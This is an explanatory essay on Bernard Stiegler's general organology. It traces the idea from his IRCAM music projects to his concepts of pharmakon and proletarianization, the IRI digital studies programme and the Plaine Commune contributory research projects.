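# Bernard Stiegler's general organology: how bodies and minds, tools and institutions shape one another

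## From musical instruments to a general method

General organology is a method for studying human life that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) developed in the early 2000s. It treats human history as the joint history of people's bodies and minds, the tools they make and the institutions they live in, on the grounds that none of these changes without the others. Stiegler called them all "organs", from the Greek *organon*, a tool or instrument. He arrived at the idea through music.

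Stiegler came to philosophy in prison. According to Les presses du réel's *Bernard Stiegler*, he was imprisoned from 1978 to 1983 for his part in an armed robbery. He later taught at Compiègne and helped run France's national audiovisual institute. In 2002 he became director of IRCAM, the Paris institute for musical and acoustic research that the composer Pierre Boulez founded in the 1970s. He left for another post at the Centre Pompidou on 1 January 2006, according to Monoskop, an online reference site for the arts.

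Organology in the ordinary sense is the study and classification of musical instruments. Curt Sachs proposed a classification early in the twentieth century, and the French ethnomusicologist André Schaeffner later tried to give the subject proper foundations. Schaeffner used the phrase "pressure of instruments" to describe how the instruments available to people shape the music they make. He also saw that deciding what counts as a musical instrument requires deciding what counts as music.

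In *Bouillonnements organologiques et enseignement musical* ("Organological ferment and the teaching of music"), Stiegler argued that organologists had defined their field too narrowly. He was IRCAM's director when he wrote the article, and he drew his reasons from the institute's work. Its research on multichannel recording was leading towards acoustic instruments with built-in pick-up and playback electronics. Composers could also simulate the physics of instruments that existed only in software, "chimeras" that did not clearly fit any classification. Stiegler thought organology should include scores, recordings, loudspeakers and programs because they now formed one system with the violin and the piano.

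### Score, phonograph, computer

Before notation, music existed only while somebody played or sang it. Even Greek writers on music theory reasoned from the strings of the lyre or the position of the holes on a pipe.

The musical staff represents time as space on a page. Stiegler dates it to the ninth century, which is early. Neumes, the signs above a text that trace the rise and fall of a melody, go back that far, but Guido of Arezzo, the monk whose score Stiegler treats as the model, worked in the eleventh. With a written score, a musician can stop the music, examine it, break it into separate notes and combine them in ways nobody has yet played. Composition becomes a separate job from performance, and performers interpret a text. Musicians use their eyes as well as their ears and hands, and teachers drill pupils in solfège, the naming and singing of written notes. Stiegler also says the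 staff must be linked to the great multiplication of instruments some centuries later, since composers working on paper wanted increasingly varied material, but he doesn't trace how the two are connected.

By the nineteenth century, the piano was the most important instrument for listening to music. In *De la misère symbolique*, first published in two volumes in 2004 and 2005, Stiegler (2013) describes how people heard operas and symphonies at home by sight-reading piano reductions. He wrote these pages on music with the musicologist Nicolas Donin. Industry already produced standard instruments in factories and supplied brass to army bands, but its customers were players.

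Edison's phonograph of 1877 separated listening from playing, much as staff notation had separated composing from playing. Its owner could hear music without reading a score or playing an instrument. Stiegler describes this listener's ear as having gone blind and lost its hands. The record business, and later radio, had a use for people who listened to several hours of music a day and made none. Schools missed the chance to teach with the phonograph. France made schooling free, secular and compulsory in March 1882, but towards the end of the century the president of a commission on music teaching wanted to keep the machine out of the classroom because it gave people deep pleasures "without any study". Stiegler suspects that the arrival of the phonograph and compulsory schooling together helped people unlearn how to listen.

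The Hungarian composer Béla Bartók had a similar worry in 1937. He wrote that radio and gramophone would do great harm if they broke people of the habit of making music. He compared people who saw no point in learning to play music to someone who sees no point in learning to read because the radio gives the news.

How much people lost is harder to say than Stiegler allows. The listener he describes before 1877 is in a bourgeois drawing room with a piano, but many people who couldn't read music heard it in church, at fairs or from passing bands. The later book helps by including singing, brass bands and choral societies, but Stiegler gives no figures in the article for how many people could play or read music before or after the phonograph.

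Musicians also trained their ears with the phonograph. As a young man, the saxophonist Charlie Parker listened repeatedly to Lester Young's solos on a hand-cranked machine, slowed them down to analyze the playing, and repeated them on his own instrument. Bartók similarly studied his recordings of central European folk music by playing them at half speed. He likened this to examining an object under a magnifying glass, and said that the study of musical folklore owed its current development to Edison. Stiegler explains that a recording stays identical from one playing to the next, so whatever sounds different on the tenth hearing comes from a change in the listener. Repeated listening thus becomes a way to analyze music without a score.

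He believes this also holds for people who cannot play. Parker and Bartók are poor examples of that, since both played. Bartók was an established composer, and Parker, who was still forming his ear and his style, could use his saxophone to try out what he heard. Their cases show that records can train the ear of someone who also plays. It is more of a conjecture that records can make an analyst of someone who has never held an instrument, though anybody who knows an album by heart will find it plausible.

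Stiegler hoped computers would go further and give people instruments for listening. Software can display sound on a screen, line up a score with a recording, and pick out pitches or separate sources. OpenMusic, a program used at IRCAM, can be used both to compose and to analyse music. Listeners also use their hands again, to mark, cut and sample. In the music industry, cheap home studios blur the line between people who produce music and people who buy it, and Stiegler cites a survey that counted a million people in France composing on their own computers. He also had a specific project in mind for schools.

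### "Écoutes signées"

The title means "signed listenings". Work began at IRCAM in the spring of 2003, reports Donin (2004), in *Manières d'écouter des sons*, and that October Stiegler (2003), in *Editorial*, written for an IRCAM festival, announced the project's public presentation and spoke of "a new era of musical organology". A signed listening is a multimedia document in which a named person shows how he or she hears a piece, and hands over the tools so that somebody else can try hearing it that way. Stiegler rested the project on four hypotheses:

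1. Listening is always particular to the listener, and some part of it resists being made into an object that others can inspect.
2. Music only ever presents itself as somebody's listening, so nobody can fully objectify the music either.
3. Technologies that objectify sound can all the same support, sharpen and even transform a person's listening.
4. People can formulate the overall result and pass it on.

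The first two are in some tension with the last, because it is unclear what a listener passes on if part of their listening stays private. Donin's answer is the signature. By signing a transcription, the transcriber vouches for it as one way of hearing the piece, gives up trying to capture the whole, and invites others to add their own.

His main example is the Italian composer Andrea Cera, who was hypnotised by a few seconds of a remix by the electronic musician Aphex Twin. Cera could not follow the superimposed loops and analyse them at the same time, so he wrote them out by hand as ten rhythmic layers. On paper he found patterns that he had been unable to hear. The IRCAM team turned his sheet into an animated grid that runs over the looping extract. A user can hide some of the layers, slow the loop down, or make one layer louder until they can hear what they have already seen. Cera also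 wanted to compare many extracts at a glance, so the team drew a second, condensed figure, which he nicknamed a "totem".

The team also designed general annotation tools alongside these one-off pieces. One lets listeners place named markers in a recording as it plays, then move, regroup and refine them each time they listen again. It opens with a single line for annotations because the designers did not want to suggest that listening divides into layers. Another moves a cursor across a scanned score in time with the recording, so that comments appear at the right bar.

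Cera's grid is good evidence for the third hypothesis, at least for one composer and one loop. Donin says that these were mock-ups, some of which did not have to work, and he describes no trial with pupils, although Stiegler meant the project for secondary schools. It was still unclear whether a fifteen-year-old who reads no music would come to hear more with such a tool.

### From music to every human activity

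Some philosophers of music would have objected to Stiegler's argument well before this point. In *La condition musicale*, a 2013 review of a book on instruments by the philosopher Bernard Sève, Szendy complained that Sève's account excluded tape recorders, microphones and loudspeakers. Sève replied that acoustic instruments come first logically as well as historically, because one has to know what a piano is to understand a synthesizer, but not the reverse. That seems right as a rule for defining instruments, but it doesn't undermine Stiegler's case. He and Donin grant that machines need not become musical instruments, and his argument requires only that the phonograph changed who plays music.

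The argument about who keeps a skill and who loses it depends little on sound. Stiegler sketched the wider method in 2004, when he argued that the senses lose old functions and take on new ones as artifacts change. Physiologists, he wrote, study the sense organs as though they were stable, while art historians study works that plainly change. He thought a single inquiry should follow bodies, artifacts and social organizations together. In a late interview with Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024), in *Bernard Stiegler*, he recalled enlarging the idea until it covered "every human activity", and using it to get biologists, historians, economists and engineers to work together. His example was water technology, which can be very good for an industrial society and can destroy an economy in India. Judging a device therefore requires looking at it in its setting. Stiegler's word for technology,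 *pharmakon*, which is Greek for both poison and remedy, expresses the same idea.

A method this broad needs specific detail to support it. The musical version has dates, machines and named listeners, and the general version is only as convincing as its comparable detail about water, work or schooling.

Much of the general version came from people other than Stiegler, and the origin of its name is disputed. Szendy says that he proposed a "general organology" in a 2002 book, with the essay "Machine and Organism" by the philosopher of biology Georges Canguilhem in mind, and that Stiegler took the idea up. The *Vocabulary* of Ars Industrialis, the association Stiegler co-founded in 2005, instead credits Canguilhem's *The Normal and the Pathological*.

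Both credits can be right, since the two works contribute different ideas. In *Machine and Organism*, a 1952 essay, Canguilhem (1992) observes that thinkers had nearly always used machines to explain organisms and rarely the reverse, which had left the notion of an "organology" undeveloped. He proposes using biological principles to understand how machines are built. *The Normal and the Pathological*, a study of health and disease, treats health as a living being's ability to set itself new norms when its surroundings change. Ars Industrialis names this book as the inspiration for the claim that no bodily organ, the brain included, changes independently of tools and institutions. The essay is a better fit for the word "organology" and the project, while the book is the more natural source for the idea of a body that remakes its own norms.

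Stiegler took from the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan the claim that human beings develop by moving their capacities outside themselves. Flint tools extend the skeleton, weapons multiply the strength of muscle, and card files, programmable looms and finally computers take over work of the nervous system. Leroi-Gourhan also held that one must participate in order to feel, and Stiegler's complaint about the passive listener rests on this idea. In later work Stiegler preferred the term *exosomatization*, which goes back to the biologist Alfred Lotka and means the making of organs outside the body. Spectacles, for example, let their owner read for another thirty years without changing the eye, and a trade of opticians grows up around them.

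The philosopher Gilbert Simondon supplied the idea of a transductive relation, which makes its terms what they are, as a work and its public make each other. Simondon had also described how factory workers lose their craft when it passes into the machine, and Stiegler compared the listener who no longer plays an instrument to these workers. The historian Bertrand Gille contributed the idea of maladjustment. He argued that since the industrial revolution, the technical system has changed so fast that government's main job is to manage the gap between it and the rest of society. The gap between the phonograph and the schoolroom of 1882 is a small example.

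Two further concepts explain how a skill or a memory can come to exist outside a person. The first, *tertiary retention*, extends a distinction by the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone listening to a tune retains the note that has just passed (primary retention) and can recall the tune the next day (secondary retention). Stiegler added memory stored in an object, such as a shopping list, which lets whoever picks it up act on what another person remembered. He considered the phonograph record especially important because it was the first object that let people replay the same stretch of time.

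*Grammatization* is the breaking of a continuous flow into separate elements that people or machines can record and repeat. Stiegler (2003), in *Analysis, grammatization and organology*, credited the concept to Sylvain Auroux, a historian of linguistics, who had proposed it in 1993. The alphabet breaks speech into such elements, and the musical staff does the same for melody. Ars Industrialis adds the machine tool, which breaks up a worker's gestures. An everyday example now is the social network, where a friendship becomes an entry in a list that the company's computers can count, sort and use to sell advertising.

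## The three kinds of organ and how they change one another

A friendship on a social network involves all three of Stiegler's kinds of organ: the friends themselves, the software that lists them, and the company that decides what to do with the list. Ars Industrialis defines general organology as a method of analysis, and calls the relation between the three transductive because "a variation in the terms of one type always involves a variation" in the other two. In his later chapter "General Ecology, Economy, and Organology", in Hörl and Burton's *General Ecology* (2017), Stiegler called the three levels "parallel but indissociable" and said that the method supplies rules for prescribing as well as for analysis. He wanted to recommend what people should do about a technology, as a doctor would.

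The first kind of organ has several names. "Physiological" describes the ear, the hand or the brain as parts of a body. "Endosomatic" means inside the body, in contrast to "exosomatic", which is used for tools. "Psychosomatic" and "psychic" include the mind, since Stiegler was more interested in attention, memory and desire than in purely bodily functions. The brain is the seat of this psychic apparatus but not the whole of it. Ars Industrialis explains that the apparatus also needs artificial supports for symbols, including language. For example, someone doing long division on paper does part of their thinking on the page, which a brain scan would miss.

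One objection to the term "organ" is that it is only a metaphor. A liver grows without anyone designing it, while the members of a law court can disagree, go on strike or resign. The word's Greek root makes it reasonable to call a hammer an organ, but etymology is a weak defence. Pavanini (2022), in *Multistability and Derrida's Différance*, offers a better one, at least for tools. Surgeons can transplant a kidney, whereas removing a pacemaker would probably kill its owner, so being detachable doesn't neatly separate artificial organs from natural ones. Pavanini argues that the function a person gains or loses is what counts. Taking away the glasses of someone with poor sight changes her relation to the world at once, though her body is intact.

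The organ metaphor is loosest for institutions, but little in the argument depends on it. The claim that minds, tools and institutions depend on one another would be the same if "part" replaced "organ". The metaphor becomes a problem when Stiegler calls a whole society "intoxicated", because anyone who makes that claim has to explain who is intoxicated and how they can tell.

### From the unfinished infant to the three organs

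Ars Industrialis calls human beings neotenic, meaning that they are born too early and essentially incomplete. They survive and grow up only with the help of artifacts, including what the association calls "crutches of the mind and spirit".

Stiegler supported this with Leroi-Gourhan's account of human origins. *Life and the Technical Transformation of Différance* explains that, for Leroi-Gourhan, changes in the skeleton freed the hands to handle tools and allowed the skull to expand. He rejected the idea that humans developed large brains first and then invented tools. Pavanini adds an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People who knap stone injure their fingers and spoil tools, but once a group depends on knapping, those who are good at it are more likely to survive and have children, so tool use helped determine which bodily traits were passed on.

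Other animals use tools too. Chimpanzees trim branches into simple spears, and in captivity they have stored stones to throw later. The oldest known stone tools, at 3.3 million years, are older than the genus *Homo*. Pavanini concedes that Stiegler sometimes treated animals as automatons, but replies that nobody has shown that another species depends, as people do, on tools that accumulate from one generation to the next. The early date of the stone tools fits Stiegler's account, which depends on tools having come before modern humans.

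The next premise is that artifacts carry memory. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, while a person's experience can survive in an object. Even a chipped stone preserves traces of some of the movements that made it, which someone who knows how to look can recognize. Children grow up among these objects, which help form their minds. Stiegler's best evidence is reading. He cites Maryanne Wolf's work on how learning to read reorganizes the brain. Nobody is born with a brain adapted to a particular script, but Heidenreich and Weber-Stein mention her comparison of readers of the Latin alphabet, Chinese script and the mixed Japanese system, which suggests that their brains differ.

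Stiegler held that artifacts work as memory only if people practise with them, through apprenticeships, rituals and teaching. Institutions set the rules for this practice. He recalled that until the twentieth century, many parents warned their children against getting lost in books, and priests told people what they should not read.

Stiegler concluded that no organ can be understood, or change, on its own. The claim about understanding follows well enough, but the claim about change doesn't. People may owe their minds to tools in general without every new tool altering how they think. It is hard to believe, for example, that moving the volume button on a phone would change the family or the state.

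"Always" also makes the definition very hard to test. A critic would have to find a change in one kind of organ that left the other two untouched, and a defender could reply that the effect is small or hasn't arrived yet. The broad idea of the mind makes testing even harder, because if a mind includes the notebooks a person thinks with, a new kind of notebook changes the mind by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. The method also provides no way to work out the size or direction of a change. In 1877, someone who knew that the phonograph would affect listeners could not have predicted from that alone whether there would be more musicians or fewer.

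The most promising reply is to treat "always" as a rule for analysis, which is useful or useless rather than true or false. If a city puts tablets in its classrooms, an organologist will look for changes in the pupils' attention and in the teachers' work, and checking only the exam results could miss both. People can then test specific claims in the ordinary way, such as the claim that fewer people played instruments once they had records.

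Stiegler seems to have accepted some of this. He told his interviewers that the long-term effects of new organs often become clear only in hindsight, and he said of remedies, "You will never be able to prove what really helps". This fits badly with the ambition to prescribe remedies, because a diagnosis is of little use if it comes after the harm is done.

### When technology bypasses minds and institutions

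Hindsight would be less of a problem if new technologies arrived slowly. In the 2017 essay, Stiegler says that when things go well, a new technology first interrupts people's settled habits and leaves them stupefied for a while. Then they develop new habits, institutions and kinds of knowledge around it. For the steam engine, the second step might include factory laws, trade unions and technical schools, although these examples aren't Stiegler's.

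Maladjustment is the gap between the two steps. Ars Industrialis uses "hyper-maladjustment" for cases where technical organs "short-circuit" both minds and institutions, so that neither can function as it should. It blames both the speed of technical change and political choices. It argues that neoliberal policy has replaced institutions with technological services that are subject to a speculative economy.

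Stiegler's example was Facebook sending an automatic invitation to everybody in a user's address book. The user doesn't think about whom to befriend, and the customs by which people used to get to know each other play no part either. In *For a Neganthropology*, he made a similar complaint about automated decisions in finance and consumer markets. He thought they bypassed people's ability to deliberate, and called the result "systemic stupidity".

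He called the resulting loss of knowledge proletarianization. A proletarian in ordinary Marxist usage owns nothing but their labour, but for Stiegler it is anyone whose knowledge has passed into a machine or a service, so a well-paid manager can be one. Dillet, in *Proletarianization, deproletarianization, and the rise of the amateur*, distinguishes three forms in Stiegler's work. Producers lose their know-how, as a weaver does to a mechanical loom. Consumers lose knowledge of how to live, such as cooking or bringing up children, to products that do it for them. The third, generalized form affects everyone, and Dillet includes in it the loss of sensibility, which would cover the record owner who no longer plays an instrument. Ars Industrialis adds the example of farmers whose right to select their own seed is in dispute.

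But handing a task over to a tool isn't always a net loss. Pavanini points out that when a tool takes over a function, the body loses some capacities and acquires others. A motorist may be unable to handle a horse but skilled at parking. To show that people know less overall, one would have to count what they have learned as well as what they have forgotten, and Stiegler listed losses much more readily than gains.

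This can sound like technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to go along with it. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein put this charge to Stiegler when he was talking about Facebook. According to Crogan's annotated bibliography of Stiegler, the scholar Ulrik Ekman made a milder criticism, that Stiegler wavered between a view of technology as autonomous and an ethical concern for the human future.

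Stiegler told the interviewers that social networks might also renew social life. Filling in a profile, for instance, can make people think about their ties to others, as if they were doing ethnography on themselves. The 2017 essay argues more generally that the technical system and social systems adjust to each other. A society adjusts by selecting among possibilities, so technology limits the choice but doesn't determine it. Kwapińska (2022), in *Technological Evolution and the Political Agency of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly reads him as giving technical organs influence but no agency, which she thinks leaves the method too centred on humans.

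That is enough to clear the theory of the charge of determinism, but Stiegler's account is still lopsided, because in it technology usually changes first and minds and institutions respond. Institutions can also change technology, as when an army commissions a new weapon or a window tax leads householders to brick up their windows. The definition allows for such cases, and the method would be better if it included more of them.

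### Poison, remedy and the test of knowledge

A society that can select among possibilities needs some way to tell a good selection from a bad one, and Stiegler uses the concept of the *pharmakon* for this. He told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that "tool" refers to an object and "pharmakon" to a relationship. A hammer is just a device to an unskilled labourer, but years of working with one have changed a mason's body and mind. By this definition, a theory or a husband can also be a pharmakon. The Greek word also meant a scapegoat, and Ars Industrialis keeps that sense as a warning, because people who have been careless with a technology may look for somebody or something to blame.

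Stiegler distinguished *adopting* a technology, which means taking it up with knowledge and care, from merely *adapting* to it, which means being rearranged by it. His example was morphine. Someone experienced can take it briefly as a painkiller at the right dose, while someone who just adapts to it may become addicted. Adoption takes time, so he thought that a rapid flow of new devices pushes people towards adaptation. Adoption also has to happen in society, not just in individual minds. One of his models was Alcoholics Anonymous, where drinkers recover by helping other drinkers and their worst experiences become useful knowledge. He said it works four times as well as hospitals but gave no source for the figure.

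Knowledge determines whether the effect is healing or harmful. Stiegler meant both expert knowledge, such as a mathematician's grasp of what an architect can safely build, and practical knowledge, such as how to cook or raise children. He distinguished both from skills, which are standardized and can be drilled, whereas knowledge lets someone find an answer suited to a particular situation.

This test may be circular. Stiegler said that people who turn a poison into a remedy can do so because they have developed a knowledge of it. If a good outcome is the only sign of that knowledge, nobody can use the test to predict the outcome. Ordinary knowledge isn't enough either, since doctors who understand morphine well sometimes become addicted to it.

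The test works better with a separate check on what people know, such as whether they can still do the task without the device, teach it to someone else, or notice when the device has gone wrong. Charlie Parker easily passes this check with the phonograph, because he could play Lester Young's solos with the machine switched off. Other cases will stay unclear. When the interviewers objected that adoption and adaptation often seem intertwined, Stiegler agreed that they can be hard to tell apart and recommended judging case by case.

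### Water, heroin and the atomic bomb

Of the hard cases Stiegler offered, the method handles water technology best, although he said almost nothing about it beyond contrasting an industrial society with India. He named neither the device nor the region. Suppose he meant motor pumps. A pump can bring steadier harvests where a public body limits how much water each farmer may draw, but it may dry up neighbours' wells where anyone who can afford a deeper well may take as much as they like. The same pump has different effects because the rules about water differ, and an engineer could not discover those rules by examining only the pump.

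Stiegler said he didn't think bebop would have been possible without heroin, and named Parker, John Coltrane and Jimi Hendrix as artists who used it. The history doesn't support this claim well. Dizzy Gillespie, who created bebop with Parker, had no heroin habit. Coltrane quit in 1957 and recorded *A Love Supreme* seven years later. Heroin was common among bebop musicians, but that doesn't show the music needed it.

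Even if it did, Stiegler would have to say whom the remedy helped. He says himself that heroin addiction destroys the brain's capacity to produce its own substances, and Parker died at thirty-four. Listeners may have gained from Parker's addiction, but it ruined him, so it is a poor example of adoption with knowledge and care.

The interviewers asked Stiegler whether some pharmaka are bad in themselves. He answered that "no pharmakon is bad per se", not even the atomic bomb, because toxicity depends on the situation. The interviewers said it would be hard to think of a situation in which the bomb helped. They also asked him to compare the mass use of khat in Somalia with chamber music in nineteenth-century Austria, and heroin with caffeine. People can misuse caffeine too, they said, but surely something in the substance makes a difference. Stiegler replied that effects can depend on circumstances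 and that no general classification of pharmaka by their nature is possible.

The interviewers make the stronger argument here. A person's relationship with heroin depends partly on what the drug does to the body. Stiegler could have granted that some things are dangerous in nearly every setting and still insisted on examining the setting. He didn't mention deterrence, the usual defence of the bomb, although it would have suited his argument because it depends on chains of command, treaties and what each government believes about the others.

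Ars Industrialis is more careful. It wants people to consider the possible benefits of any pharmakon first, but it allows them to prohibit one whose effects are so toxic that societies cannot feasibly adopt it within the limits of geography and biology. The association says nuclear power raises the question of whether such adoption is feasible. This position is consistent with Stiegler's slogan if "bad per se" means bad in every conceivable world. But a technology that is bad in every world people could actually bring about is bad enough to ban, so on that reading the slogan has no practical force.

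### Ihde, Verbeek and the umbrella

Like Stiegler, postphenomenologists think that a technology depends on its setting. The American philosopher Don Ihde founded their school, and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed it. They call this dependence *multistability*. An umbrella keeps off the rain and can also serve as a weapon. A totem pole is a sacred object in one culture and an exhibit in another culture's museum. Ihde and Verbeek use such cases against older philosophers, such as Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, whom they accuse of treating Technology as a single force with its own direction.

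Pavanini argues that this criticism does not apply to Stiegler, because he too defined technology by what it does. He considered an artifact technology only while people could use it to pass experience to one another. This takes multistability further than Ihde and Verbeek do, because it means an artifact can stop being technology.

They also differ over how deep the connection between people and tools goes. Verbeek describes a "cyborg relation" in which the two merge so completely that nobody can separate them, and his examples are recent, such as psychiatric drugs and implants. Stiegler thought something like this had been true since the first stone tools. Pavanini notes that postphenomenologists have been moving towards Stiegler's view, and that in 2019 Ihde wrote about the role of tools in human origins.

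Pavanini prefers Stiegler mainly because, if tools form people's capacity to think, they can also take it away, and Pavanini believes postphenomenology neglects this. He may be slightly unfair to Ihde, who wrote that instruments reduce some parts of experience while they magnify others. An observer looking through a telescope sees the moon's craters but loses sight of its place in the sky, and can recover that view by looking up from the eyepiece. Stiegler worried about losses that are harder to undo because the skill has gone and nobody is left to teach it.

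## Digital studies: the method as a research programme

In December 2012, Stiegler and his colleagues at the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which he had founded at the Centre Pompidou, argued that digital instruments change what scientists study as well as how they work. Their example was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which physicists use to study single atoms. The microscope moves a very fine needle across a surface, almost touching it, and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current changes sharply with distance, so a computer can turn thousands of readings into a picture in which the bumps are atoms. Physicists can't check this picture with the naked eye, as someone who doubts a telescope can by looking at the moon.

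IRI's *Digital Studies, organologie des savoirs et technologies industrielles de la connaissance* (2012), the programme for a two-day conference, makes the argument with two examples. The first is nanophysics, which it says can only exist through this digital instrument. The claim revives an idea of the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, who held in the 1930s that modern physicists partly produce the phenomena they study. The second example is genomics, where biologists treat the chemical units of DNA as information for computers to process.

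The scanning tunnelling microscope is a better example of dependence on instruments than of dependence on computers, because its inventors, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, assembled a famous early image of a silicon surface by hand from the paper traces of a chart recorder. Genomics is a stronger example of dependence on computers, because nobody could piece together the three billion letters of human DNA by hand.

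### Digital humanities as one branch

Digital humanities is the use of computers in subjects such as history and literature. IRI compared it with the older "auxiliary sciences", such as archive-keeping and the study of inscriptions. IRI wanted to make it one branch of *digital studies*, which would also cover physics, biology and the practical knowledge of everyday life. The conference speakers included Maryanne Wolf, the sociologist Dominique Cardon and people from France Télévisions and the software company Dassault Systèmes. The book *Digital Studies: organologie des savoirs et technologies de la connaissance* followed in 2014. In 2021 IRI's director, Puig, built a talk around the book. The talk, *Itinéraire en organologie*, was about the route from IRCAM's work to IRI's.

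Stiegler put the contrast more sharply in an interview, *Digital knowledge, obsessive computing, short-termism and need for a negentropic Web* (2016). He said that historians who search a digitized archive don't really change their view of what death is, whereas anyone who seriously studies digital text has to reconsider what language is.

This is unfair to some of the people he had in mind. The literary critic Franco Moretti used computers to trace patterns across thousands of novels, more than anyone could read, and this changed what he was studying. The clearer difference is that Stiegler wanted scholars to design their own instruments. In *'Digital studies'*, a lecture given in Leuven in September 2014, he said that universities should not simply adapt to whatever companies offered them.

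### Contributory research and contributive categorization

Stiegler thought innovation now moved so fast that knowledge always came too late. His answer was *contributory research*, in which non-academics join the research team because they care about the problem. He took the principle from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In Lewin's "action research" of the 1940s, researchers studied a social problem while working with the people involved to change it.

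IRI describes its procedure in its 2025 activity report, *Rapport d'activités 2025*. Researchers first talk to residents, associations, firms and officials to find out what people already know and what troubles them. One or two committed local people help them set up a workshop, where researchers and residents learn from each other and try out solutions. The group then works out how its new knowledge could support paid activity, and a local body chooses indicators to measure that knowledge. The researchers publish as they go so that residents can criticize the work.

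*Contributive categorization* applies a similar idea to teaching. Computers sort things into categories, and Stiegler wanted students to understand categories by making them and arguing about them. He tried this with his course on Plato's *Republic*. Students marked their notes in green for what they had clearly understood, red for problems, blue for comments and yellow for keywords. They put the notes on a shared platform, where an algorithm compared their interpretations to find agreements and differences. Other software let them form groups to argue about the differences. Stiegler imagined them later editing the course together, in several versions.

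Stiegler had good reason to start with notes, because a student who takes them has to select, whereas a phone recording of a lecture keeps every word. The student may also discover years later that they misunderstood the text. The "signed listenings" at IRCAM also made a person's selection visible to others. In the seminar *Making a MOUK* (2016), Stiegler added that people form concepts by consolidating their annotations, among which he included associations in memory. He wanted communities of annotators to dispute interpretations in public, and search engines to take account of their disputes.

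The software for the Plato course was still in testing when Stiegler described it. He did not say how many students took part or compare them with students who took ordinary notes, so it is unclear whether the software helped anyone understand Plato better. The organizers had also chosen the four colours, which left students less room to invent categories than the name suggests.

IRI had another annotation program, *Lignes de temps* ("timelines"), in which a viewer can divide a film into segments and attach comments to them. By the early 2010s, the institute was planning to make it part of a social network.

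### Singularity and particularity

In the 2016 interview, Stiegler objected that the existing networks treat a singularity, which defines itself, as a particularity, which is defined by the set it belongs to. For example, a woman might play the same sad song every evening because her father used to sing it. A streaming service groups her with the many other people who play sad songs at night and recommends what they played, without taking her reason for listening into account.

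Stiegler believed the early Web had let people publish, search for and compare what made each of them singular. As traffic grew, the Web needed expensive data centres, and Silicon Valley companies lobbied for data formats suited to calculation. He said he knew this partly from working with the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the Web. In his view, Amazon, Google and Facebook now existed only to compute on data. He admired Wikipedia as an exception, because its contributors used bots without leaving interpretation to them.

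But he also said that computation "necessarily" turns singularities into particularities. That would also apply to his own algorithm, which compares one student's red marks with everybody else's. The important difference is that the student can see the category, object to it and find others who were puzzled by the same passage, while the woman with the sad song usually can't see which group the service has put her in. Stiegler's distinction works better as a complaint about who controls the categories than about calculation.

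### The alternative social network

Stiegler refused to use Facebook, and from 2011 to 2014 he tried to develop an alternative at IRI. The computer scientist Harry Halpin led the design. As he and the media theorist Geert Lovink later explained in *Another Social Network is Possible!*, Facebook attaches every update to an individual profile. Halpin and the philosopher Yuk Hui proposed starting instead with a group that has a shared project.

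Halpin and several interns built a prototype called Social Web. They began with Crabgrass, an open-source program by the activist collective Riseup, in which a small invited group shares one timeline and has its own wikis, forums and files. Crabgrass kept all its groups on a single server, but the IRI version let people on different servers share, discuss and tag material across groups. The plan was to add *Lignes de temps* so that groups could also index films and texts together.

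IRI couldn't afford the programmers to develop the prototype further. The major browsers didn't support the W3C annotation standard the plan required, and Halpin left the W3C over its support for copy-protection technology. He and Lovink don't say how many people used the prototype.

They do claim some influence for it. Halpin started work at the W3C on social web standards, parts of which now underlie the Fediverse, a loose network of independently run social sites. He and Stiegler then joined a European project, NEXTLEAP, that worked on Messaging Layer Security, a protocol for encrypting group messages. IRI's share of the credit is hard to judge, because Halpin was describing his own work and engineers at several companies, including Facebook, also helped develop the protocol. Encryption stops outsiders from reading what a group writes, but it doesn't help the members compare their interpretations,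 which was Stiegler's original aim.

### Plaine Commune

In 2017 IRI began a workshop in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris that includes Saint-Denis. Since 2018 it has run a wider programme there, the "contributory learning territory". The philosopher Anne Alombert, who has since written about AI, took part in the programme, according to the publisher's notice for her *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025).

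The programme treats the knowledge that residents practise as the source of a place's wealth. Stiegler's circle wanted to support this knowledge with a "contributory income", which remains a proposal. It is modelled on the French scheme that supports performers and stage crews between jobs. Residents would receive the income while they learned and would renew their right to it by doing intermittent work that used their knowledge.

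The 2017 workshop was about small children and screens. The child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière had raised the problem with IRI, and the workshop brought together parents, researchers and staff from a mother-and-child health centre. It led to a course, *Raisonnons nos écrans* (roughly, "Let's be sensible about our screens"), which ran from 2022 to 2025. In all, 55 early-childhood professionals and 34 parents took part, in six groups that each met nine times. IRI reports that before the course, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families said they didn't know enough to deal with the subject. Afterwards, 90% of participants said they were well enough equipped. Some of the parents later founded an association, En Veille, which runs its own workshops.

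This is the programme's best use of general organology. The organizers looked at parents' habits, the design of apps and the institutions around the family, because they had found that simply telling parents to switch screens off didn't work. The evidence of success is thin, though. Participants said they had reduced screen time, but IRI gives no independent measurement or comparison group. Parents can also feel better informed without their children watching any less.

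EPURE, a study with the Saint-Denis hospital, local doctors and the city, is meant to test whether this kind of support works. It is due to include 290 families whose children are under three and heavily exposed to screens. Parents will watch a video and attend two small workshops led by other parents. At the end of 2025 the team was still preparing the video and had no results.

IRI also took a financial risk on a local currency, the ECO. Its *Rapport d'activités 2022* (2023) described the project as a bet on an ecological transition involving "the living, the social and the technical", and linked the investment to the institute's loss that year. The currency eventually had 650 individual members and 105 professional ones. They averaged 50 transactions a week, worth about 11 ecos each, which is less than one eco a week per individual member. People could earn 10 ecos by having an appliance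 repaired, or 5 by joining a series of cooking sessions.

The cooking sessions were more successful. Starting in January 2024, 128 people took part in 22 sessions and made nearly 1,000 portions at €0.70 to €2 each. But funding from the legacy of the 2024 Olympics ended, and the organization behind the ECO currency went into court-ordered liquidation on 18 December 2025. The ECO's rewards were too small to be much of a test of whether a contributory income could work.

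In a third project, pupils redesign parts of their neighbourhoods in Luanti, a free game similar to Minecraft. They choose images from fictional worlds they like, lay out ideas on an aerial photograph, build them in the game and present them to planners and officials. In 2025, IRI started a series of these workshops at a school in Clichy-sous-Bois, outside Plaine Commune. IRI does not report how many of the pupils' ideas planners have adopted.

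### After Stiegler

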